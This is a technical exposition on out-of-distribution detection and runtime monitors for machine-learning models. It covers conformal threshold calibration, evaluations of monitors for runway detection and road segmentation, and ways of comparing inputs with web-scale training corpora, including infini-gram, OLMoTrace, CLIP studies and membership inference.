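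The table gives AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5*. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, to reduce the influence of directions that have little to do with class. ASH removes many activations before the network computes its class scores.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
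| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method is best on every dataset and network. ASH ranks first on ImageNet but last on CIFAR-10, and its lead on ImageNet depends on the network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a different type of network, Swin-T, and reports an average of 0.454 for ASH on ImageNet, which is worse than guessing.

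More recent papers often report a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its false exclusion rate is 5%. In the next table, the first three columns of figures come from the Swin-T tests. The last comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who used a larger pretrained network and picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each set. Those figures are optimistic, because a developer who does not know which unfamiliar images will appear cannot choose the detector to suit them. The "++" marks a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales features to length one.

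| Unfamiliar images | Group | k-th nearest neighbour | Relative Mahalanobis++ | Vendi novelty score | Best of 21, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 31.9% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | Far | 39.6% | 29.6% | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 39.7% | 40.7% | 42.9% | 21.2% |
| NINCO (varied objects) | Near | 59.3% | 51.1% | 41.9% | 16.9% |
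| SSB-hard (980 categories) | Near | 87.4% | 84.1% | 70.0% | 33.1% |

The larger network has much lower miss rates, but its pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, which may have lowered its miss rate on that set. Some of the sets also contain images of ImageNet categories by mistake, which raises miss rates because correctly accepting one of these images counts as a miss. NINCO's creators checked its images by hand to remove such cases.

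All these figures come from tests in which the familiar images look like the training images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added images of familiar objects that look different, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and required monitors to accept them. This lowered the near AUROC of most methods on ImageNet by more than 10 percentage points.

The 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k are even harder to detect. The best detector for the larger network missed 65.0% of them, and the lowest miss rate for any of the eight supervised networks was 64.4%. The images come from ImageNet's validation set, where the original annotators had mislabelled them. For example, a picture of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, was labelled "electric ray". Because the images have the same style and source as the familiar ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in how people collected them.

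This origin also makes it doubtful that the images are out-of-distribution. They make up 1.3% of the validation set, and if the training set contains similar mistakes, such images are ordinary draws from the training distribution. A monitor that measures resemblance to the training data would then be unlikely to reject them, even though they belong to none of the declared categories.

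## Setting the threshold and measuring what rejection gains

The AUROC compares scores across all possible thresholds, but a monitor in operation uses only one. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but not that developers can find it, as Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* Developers usually fix the false exclusion rate and accept the resulting detection rate.

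### Conformal calibration

Developers set aside some in-distribution examples that they have not used to train the model or fit the score. Suppose they have 999 of these calibration examples and accept a false exclusion rate of 5%. They sort the examples' OOD scores and set the threshold at the 950th smallest.

The number 950 comes from counting ranks. Adding a new input's score to the 999 calibration scores makes 1,000 scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 950th smallest calibration score only if it has one of the 50 ranks from 951 to 1,000, so the probability of rejection is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument works for any distribution and any scoring function.

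For n calibration examples and a budget ε, Christensen and colleagues compute

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the k-th highest calibration score. It exists only if k is at least 1, so n must be at least 1/ε − 1. A budget of 5% needs at least 19 examples and a budget of 0.1% at least 999, in which case the threshold is the highest score of all.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value,

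p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If 20 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the input's score, p is 0.021. Rejecting every input with p ≤ 0.05 gives the same decisions as the threshold.

The inputs have to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Frames from a few video recordings generally violate it, because frames from the same recording resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other recordings. Reusing the examples that define the score also breaks the condition. If the score is the distance to the nearest training image, every training image scores zero, so a threshold based on those scores would reject nearly everything new.

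The guarantee does not cover how many OOD inputs the monitor catches. A monitor that scored inputs at random would meet the 5% budget exactly, but would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the method flags outliers effectively only if the score is good. In the synthetic trials by Christensen and colleagues, false exclusion rates stayed close to their targets, and the monitor excluded at least 93.6% of points outside the true region. The 93.6% figure depended on the score and on where the researchers placed the points.

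### What one calibration set guarantees

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. Any particular set gives a threshold somewhat too high or too low. With 999 examples, the actual false exclusion rate is between about 3.9% and 6.2% for nine sets out of ten, and above 5% for nearly half. A 0.1% budget requires at least 999 examples, and the threshold is much less reliable with only that many. The probability that the actual rate exceeds 0.2%, twice the budget, is 0.998^999, or about 14%.

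Bates and colleagues warn that a developer with an "unlucky" calibration set has this problem for every later input. They therefore propose a stricter correction, which keeps the false exclusion rate within the budget for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. For a single threshold and 999 examples, that guarantee requires using the 959th smallest score instead of the 950th, which lowers the average false exclusion rate to 4.1% but means the monitor catches fewer OOD inputs. Their correction is stricter still because it covers all thresholds at once. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for both versions, also notes that the stronger guarantee tends to reduce detection.

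Sharing one calibration set also affects tests for a shift in a whole batch of inputs. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too large. It assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are slightly correlated because an unlucky calibration set moves all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. They also provide a corrected cut-off.

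### How many alarms are right

Most alarms can be false even when the false exclusion rate is low. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the monitor catches 80% of them at a false exclusion rate of 5%. It then flags 80 OOD inputs and 495 in-distribution inputs, so only about 14% of its alarms are right.

| | OOD inputs | Ordinary inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
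| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are right. Even a perfect detection rate would raise this share only to 17%, because the large number of ordinary inputs would still produce 495 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be right at a detection rate of 80%, the false exclusion rate would have to fall to 0.8%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are wrong. Bates and colleagues consider it sensible to control this rate when each alarm costs money, as when a bank has to review every transaction that its software flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the rate for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iq/m, where q is the tolerated share of wrong alarms, and flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*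 (2024) applies this kind of control to outlier detection and notes that the p-values depend on each other because they are computed from the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below q.

The procedure needs many calibration examples. With 999, no p-value can be below 0.001, so for 10,000 inputs and q = 10%, i has to be at least 100. The procedure therefore flags either no inputs or at least 100. About 10 ordinary inputs will score above every calibration example, so roughly 90 of the 100 OOD inputs must also do so for the procedure to flag anything. With 99,999 calibration examples, it can flag a single input. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can decide, which may suit a bank but not a car that has to respond to each image immediately.

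### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

So far, we have counted an alarm as correct if the input was OOD. But developers of safety-related systems mainly want to reject wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a poor proxy for detecting wrong outputs, because models are often right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones.

To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar images and ran every combination through two networks. The unfamiliar sets contained images from new categories, images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, or adversarial attacks, which are images with small changes designed to make the network fail. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could reject every unfamiliar image and no familiar one.

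For new categories, all the rejected outputs were wrong, but the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors because it missed all those on familiar images. For altered images and attacks, it usually missed a larger share of the errors, and it also rejected many correct answers.

The result depends on the share of test images that are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images, like the CIFAR-10 network in the first section. If half the test images show new categories, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 1% do, 10,000 images include 100 unfamiliar ones and about 624 errors on familiar ones, so the same detector catches only 14% of errors. When unfamiliar images are rare, most errors may therefore be on familiar images, and no OOD detector can remove those.

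Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, and found that doing so can change which monitor looks best. This criterion also affects how developers should fit a monitor. One method, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training images' features and rejects inputs outside them. Misclassified training images are often outliers that stretch the boxes. When the researchers left these images out, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were justified.

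This standard is also limited, because developers can count errors only on labelled inputs and cannot collect labelled examples of every condition that might arise. Rejecting an unfamiliar input can be a reasonable precaution even if the model happens to be right about it.

### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

If developers know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect, they can choose the threshold that works best on examples of it. Dang and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps. They used 24 monitors, each a combination of one of three image collections, one of two networks and one of four scores, and nine kinds of threat like those in the previous experiment. For each threat, they chose thresholds using four sets of images:

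- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- all of these together.

In each case they picked the threshold with the best result on the chosen set, then tested it on separate images. One measure was the geometric mean of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that rejects 80% of errors and accepts 95% of correct answers scores √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. Rejecting everything scores zero, which is useful because thresholds chosen with F1, another common measure, rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials.

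Thresholds worked best when chosen with examples of the actual threat, and examples of other threats were not an adequate substitute. When developers did not know the threat, using familiar images alone, with the geometric mean, worked better than adding a mixture of unrelated threats. Dang and colleagues suggest that the mixture spreads the scores too widely because it includes both drastic changes that leave the answer correct and invisible ones that make it wrong.

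They also tested thresholds set, by common convention, to accept 95% of correct answers. These rejected fewer correct answers than thresholds chosen by the geometric mean, as intended, but balanced the two shares less well. They conclude that published results may be too optimistic if researchers tuned and tested their monitors on the same kinds of threat.

### Three monitors for runway detection

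In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. They used LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset whose training images come from Google Earth Studio.

The declared domain, which follows an earlier dataset specification for landing, requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. It also limits six measured parameters. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and have a roll angle of at most 10° to either side. The researchers checked the 12,212 training images against these six limits and kept only the 7,868 (64%) that met them all. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these and used the other 1,458 for validation.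 The validation images showed different runways, because images of the same runway are too similar for a fair test.

The three monitors work in sequence.

1. The operating-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six ranges. In flight these values would come from other sensors. The dataset has no weather records, so the monitor cannot check the weather.
2. The image-statistics monitor computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of the four values is in the extreme tails of a distribution fitted to the training images.
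3. The model-internals monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box. It examines the network's last-layer values for each runway it has detected, and rejects the image if they lie outside boxes drawn around the values for correct detections.

Dario and colleagues reserve the term OOD for the second monitor, because it depends only on the input. In their scheme, the feature-based scores of the previous section count as monitors of the model's scope, because an unusual feature can come from an unusual image or a network error. Valentin and colleagues instead use OOD for checks on the model's output.

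The clean test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else as a runway, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one. The percentages below are shares of all test images, and the last column gives the number of correct outputs rejected per error rejected.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Correct outputs lost per error caught |
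|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 3.5 |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.7 |
| Model internals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 1.7 |
| Operating domain and model internals | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 2.7 |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 3.2 |

Together, the monitors cut the share of images with undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images. Much of the improvement comes from accepting fewer images. The monitors rejected 40.8% in total, and the error rate among the accepted images was still 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would discard 4.0 correct outputs for each error caught, so the first two monitors did little better than chance on this test.

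Dario and colleagues see the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% they would catch if each caught its own share independently of the others.

The operating-domain monitor performed poorly because the network worked almost as well outside the declared ranges as inside them. The network was wrong on 22% of the images outside and 20% of those inside, although all its training images came from inside. Some of these "needless" rejections are therefore ones the declaration requires, and the figures may depend more on how narrowly the engineers set the ranges than on the monitor.

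The image-statistics monitor rejected 18% of the test images inside the declared ranges. The researchers give 1% as an example cut-off. If they removed 1% at each end of all four distributions, at most 8% of images like the training images should fall outside. A poor fit of the distributions could explain part of the gap, but the training images also show only 22 runways and don't cover the scenery around the new ones. A threshold based on thousands of images from a few places can be much too strict, because those images are not exchangeable with images from new places.

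### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three levels of severity. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the operating-domain monitor could not detect the changes. The table gives six of the 15 conditions.

| Corruption | Images with errors | Image statistics: errors accepted | Image statistics: all images rejected | Model internals: errors accepted | Model internals: all images rejected |
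|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 4.3% | 81.0% | 21.5% | 15.1% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 100% | 32.7% | 21.0% |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 15.3% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 12.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 32.6% | 17.0% |
| Noise, small | 31.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 28.0% | 15.3% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 0% | 100% | 76.9% | 13.2% |

The monitors' roles were now reversed. The image-statistics monitor left no undetected errors in six of the 15 conditions, but only because it rejected every image in five of them and 99.8% in the sixth. With a small amount of noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected almost all of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues consider such high rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice.

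The image-statistics monitor also missed one kind of corruption. It rejected 19.4% of the images under medium frosted blur, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejected without corruption, although the network's error rate had nearly doubled. This blur apparently leaves the four statistics within their usual ranges.

The model-internals monitor was the most efficient on clean images but failed badly under heavy noise. Of the few images it rejected, 36% contained errors, compared with 89% of those it accepted, so its rejections were worse than random. This is probably because it examines only the runways the network has detected, so it may have nothing to examine if noise hides the runway completely.

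Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system, meaning how often it can deliver a correct output, is still too low for safety-critical use. They judged each image separately, but in a real landing the system could use earlier images to make up for an occasional rejected one. This would help less if the monitor rejected many similar images in a row.

### Rejecting parts of road scenes

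A monitor can also reject part of an output. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) studied networks that assign each pixel of a road scene to one of 19 classes, such as road or pedestrian. They measured the Mahalanobis distance between a pixel's 19 class probabilities and the average for its predicted class, and rejected pixels whose distance was too large.

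They described each threshold by two numbers, coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that still receive a prediction. Risk is one minus the overlap between predicted and correct regions, where overlap is again the shared area divided by the combined area. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%.

All three networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. The table gives the coverage remaining at a risk of 15%. The two DeepLab networks use different feature extractors.

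| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation set, Karlsruhe | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

On new Cityscapes images, rejecting less than 1% of the pixels reduced PSPNet's risk from 17.5% without a monitor to 15%. On the American and Israeli images, meeting the risk limit required rejecting nearly all the pixels. Even the best network could keep half of them only if the limit was raised to 28.6%.

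The networks made more errors on these images, and the distance was worse at detecting those errors. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect pixels was 0.88 to 0.89 on new Cityscapes images but 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K. In several cases, a stricter threshold even increased PSPNet's risk, because the monitor removed correct pixels and kept confident mistakes. A threshold that works on familiar scenes may therefore fail on unfamiliar ones, where errors are more common.

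Unfamiliar streets explain only part of the decline. The datasets also use different cameras, some BDD100K images do not face forward, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. But the method had an advantage it would not have in a car, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image, which they describe as infeasible in operation.

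They call a whole dataset in-distribution if some threshold meets the safety requirement. By this definition, the KITTI-360 validation images are in-distribution for two of the networks and OOD for the third, although all three were trained on the same data. Guérin and colleagues suggest a similar definition based on a network's accuracy over a set of images. Developers can test whether a dataset meets either definition, but they can't use either one to classify a single new image.

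## Models trained on web-scale text and images

The monitors described so far compare an input with a dataset collected for one task, but large language models learn from a large part of the public web. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Nobody declared an operational design domain for such a corpus. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observe that developers typically describe how they made a web corpus but not what it contains.

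Few new inputs are clearly unlike all the text in a web-scale training set. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) compared held-out documents from the Pile, a public text collection, with the 360 billion tokens of its training part, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out ones. For each held-out token, the paper measured the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also appears in the training part. The median length was six tokens. Most longer passages are new, however. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^18 sequences of four tokens, and a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens can contain at most 4.6 × 10^12 of them.

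A typical new prompt is a new arrangement of familiar pieces. How often the training data contain those pieces, and whether the model can combine them, matter more than whether the data contain the exact prompt. For example, the invented prompt "When did the University of Washington close its school of falconry?" uses only ordinary words, but the school probably never existed. Developers have several ways to compare such a prompt with the training data.

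### Counting what a corpus contains

Elazar and colleagues audited ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. They counted documents, websites, duplicates and common word sequences. When there were too many different items to store, they counted short codes computed from the items, which saves memory but occasionally counts two different items as one.

About half the documents in two of the corpora, RedPajama and the image captions of LAION-2B-en, are duplicates. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion captions belong to 342 million groups of identical texts, so there are about 1.41 billion distinct captions. The copies are part of the training distribution, so a region can look densely covered because one page was copied many times. The audit also found artefacts of data preparation, such as nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile being exactly 8,194 characters long because a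 set of mathematics exercises was cut to that length.

The researchers also searched four corpora for test questions from 82 benchmarks. For 15 benchmarks, at least one corpus contained 5% or more of the test examples, and RedPajama contained every test example from COPA, a test of causal reasoning. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports notable overlap between three large corpora and 12 of 24 benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark may partly reflect remembered answers, so it is a poor estimate of accuracy on new questions.

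For the falconry prompt, an audit gives only background information, such as how much text comes from university websites. Like the expert's counts of male and female speakers in the MLEAP trials, it covers only the categories someone thought to count.

### Searching for exact word sequences

Infini-gram can count any sequence of tokens in a corpus. It uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text. Take the string "aabaca". Its six suffixes, one starting at each position, are in alphabetical order

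a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca.

The array stores the starting positions of the suffixes, counted from 0, as 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Suffixes that begin with the same sequence are next to each other. The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times, and only the third begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once. Because the list is sorted, a search can halve the remaining range at every step, so about 40 steps are enough for a trillion tokens. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for RedPajama.

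A query in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation found 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, or 1.7 per million tokens, in 0.73 milliseconds. A similar query in infini-gram mini counted 893,632 occurrences in an index of a 2025 web crawl. The university is clearly mentioned often, but the counts include duplicates and do not show what information the documents contain about it.

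The next step could be to search for the university and "falconry" together. By default, the tool counts two phrases as occurring together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the tool examines a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain it. If each of the 2.35 million mentions of the university were in a separate document, and 20 of those documents also mentioned falconry nearby, the sample would have about a 65% chance of missing all 20. Raising the sample limit to its maximum of 500,000 lowers that chance to under 1%. Even if a search reliably found no matches, some documents might use "UW" or "hawking" instead.

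Infini-gram can also predict the next token w from the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus:

P(w | ending) = count(ending followed by w) / count(ending).

On the held-out Pile documents, the method gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, and in more than 75% when the matching ending had at least 15 tokens. A long match therefore suggests that the text is continuing as it does in the training data. But Liu and colleagues found the method poor at recalling facts, which the falconry question requires.

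### Tracing an answer and searching by similarity

OLMoTrace applies the same kind of index to a model's response.

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing sentence boundaries.
2. It keeps the stretches whose tokens are jointly the rarest, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
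4. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and response.

In a test on 98 conversations, the responses averaged 458 tokens, or about 23 stretches each, and the first three steps took 4.5 seconds on average.

Suppose the model falsely answers that the University of Washington closed its school of falconry in 1936. OLMoTrace might still find "University of Washington closed its" in one document and "school of falconry" in another. Liu and colleagues caution users not to treat the retrieved documents as evidence for the response or as its cause.

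Word-for-word matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on extracts of 7 tokens. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, it did 30 to 45 percentage points worse than HST on a measure of how highly the true source ranks, because each new name breaks the match.

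Similarity search tolerates changes of wording. Developers convert every training item into an embedding and look for those nearest to the new input, as in the nearest-neighbour method for feature space. For the falconry prompt, this might return pages about falconry clubs and closed university departments. These would show that the training data covers the topics, but not whether the school existed. The search depends on what the embedding network preserves, so feature collapse can affect it too.

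### CLIP and unfamiliar styles

CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, classifies a picture by choosing the category name that fits it best. It recognises sketches and paintings of ImageNet's objects far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. Either it works better on unfamiliar styles, or its training data already contain them.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured how close each test image was to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, accuracy was 35% for images without a close neighbour and up to 69% for those with a near-copy. Similarity to the training data clearly helped, but CLIP still misclassified almost a third of the drawings with a near-copy.

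They then retrained CLIP on reduced data. They started by combining a deduplicated LAION with the ImageNet training set, which gave 201 million images. For every test image, they removed all the LAION images that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet training image did. This made the test images as distant from CLIP's training data as from the ImageNet training set. ImageNet-R contains paintings and other artistic renditions.

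| Images removed from the training data | Number removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Judging by the usual relationship for ImageNet-trained networks, one that matched CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs would recognise only about 14% of the sketches. CLIP recognised 45%, even though the nearest training image was equally far away in both cases. Close resemblance between training and test images therefore explains little of CLIP's advantage, and a distance threshold may be a poor guide to a model's accuracy.

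The experiment left many drawings in the training data. If a test image showed a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could remain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers. At a precision of 98%, the classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the deduplicated LAION. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily reduced dataset were renditions.

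The researchers then trained CLIP on four datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracies on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong style.

| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
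| Natural images, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. Adding renditions alone restored the accuracy, which suggests that the drop was not due to the natural-only dataset's lack of ambiguous images. The relative loss was similar for datasets of 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers expect it to persist at larger scales, which they did not test.

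The later study corrects the earlier one's conclusion that CLIP generalises well to unfamiliar styles, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. Removing the closest matches from the training data lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on sketches, while removing the style lowered it by about 22 points on renditions. Having many examples of the style, including ones of other objects, helped most.

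This finding is hard to turn into a monitor, because somebody first has to name the style and label examples of it. Even then, at the strict setting, the classifier for natural images recognised only 43% of the images in the natural test sets, so a monitor that accepted only those images would have a false exclusion rate of 57%.

### Rare concepts and new combinations

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked how accuracy depends on the number of training examples of a concept. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs whose caption and image both contained it, using a separate network to tag the images. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

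Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each equal gain required multiplying that number. The table shows average classification accuracy for two of the CLIP models. CC-12M is a smaller collection of about 12 million captioned images.

| Training pairs containing the concept | Trained on CC-12M (ViT-B-16) | Trained on LAION-400M (ViT-L-14) |
|---|---|---|
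| 0 | 16.5% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 76.7% |

From the third row to the last, the number of examples increases a hundredfold, while the first model gains 25 percentage points and the second gains 14. The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, and also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

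A monitor should not reject a concept simply because its count is zero. In the first row, the larger model classified such concepts correctly 60% of the time, slightly more often than concepts with one to ten examples. Udandarao and colleagues note that their counting can miss examples. The model may also have learned enough from related concepts to classify these correctly.

To test models on rare concepts directly, they collected 130,000 images of the 290 least frequent concepts, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M (ViT-B-32) scored 60.2% on ImageNet and 32.9% on the rare concepts. One of the strongest models scored 83.4% and 71.9%, so the gap was smaller for better models but still present. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since rare species can also be harder to tell apart.

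Concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the training collections, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97. Developers who cannot inspect a closed corpus could therefore use open ones to guess which concepts are rare in it.

Counting how often each concept appears does not show how often concepts appear together. The 4,029 concepts form 8.1 million pairs and about 10.9 billion triples. If two concepts each appear in one image out of 100,000, independently of each other, a collection of 400 million images contains on average 0.04 images with both. To recognise such rare combinations, a model must combine what it has learned about each concept separately. The 2023 CLIP study left open whether a model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can recognise sketches of dogs. The 2024 study provides partial evidence that it can, since models trained on more natural images needed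 far fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### Why likelihood does not reveal membership

Outsiders usually cannot search the corpus of a closed model, but some can obtain the probability the model assigns to a text. A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell from such outputs whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version classifies a text as training data if the model assigns it a high probability.

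*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. In most settings, the attacks did barely better than guessing. One reason is that training passes over a huge dataset only a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. As with the images of house numbers, likelihood also depends on how predictable the content is. A random password that appeared once in the training data can have a lower likelihood than a copy of a standard legal notice that was never in it.

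Suppose the average negative log-likelihood per token is 2.98 for texts in the training data and 3.00 for comparable texts outside it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between texts in each group. If both distributions are Gaussian, the AUROC for classifying single texts is 0.51, barely above chance. With 10,000 texts from each group, however, the difference between the averages is nearly three standard errors. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent attacks combine many texts in this way to test whether a whole dataset was in the training data.

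A stronger attack compares the model with reference models, some trained with the text and some without it, which helps to correct for how predictable the text is. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied such an attack to models with up to a billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack detected members of the training set, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, which is too low for reliable decisions about single texts.

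Membership is also poorly defined for text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may largely overlap with one inside it. A lightly edited training text no longer matches the original string but may contain the same sensitive information. Even a perfect membership test would not show whether the model can answer a prompt correctly.

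### Instructions, preferences and reinforcement learning

Language models are usually trained on several more datasets after the web corpus. The datasets differ widely in size, as Liu and colleagues' figures for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct in the OLMoTrace paper show.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

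The post-training data contain instructions with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning whose solutions a program can check. They make up about one in 2,900 training tokens but strongly influence how the model responds. In one case, the model correctly answered a competition problem, and OLMoTrace found a step of that answer word for word in the post-training data.

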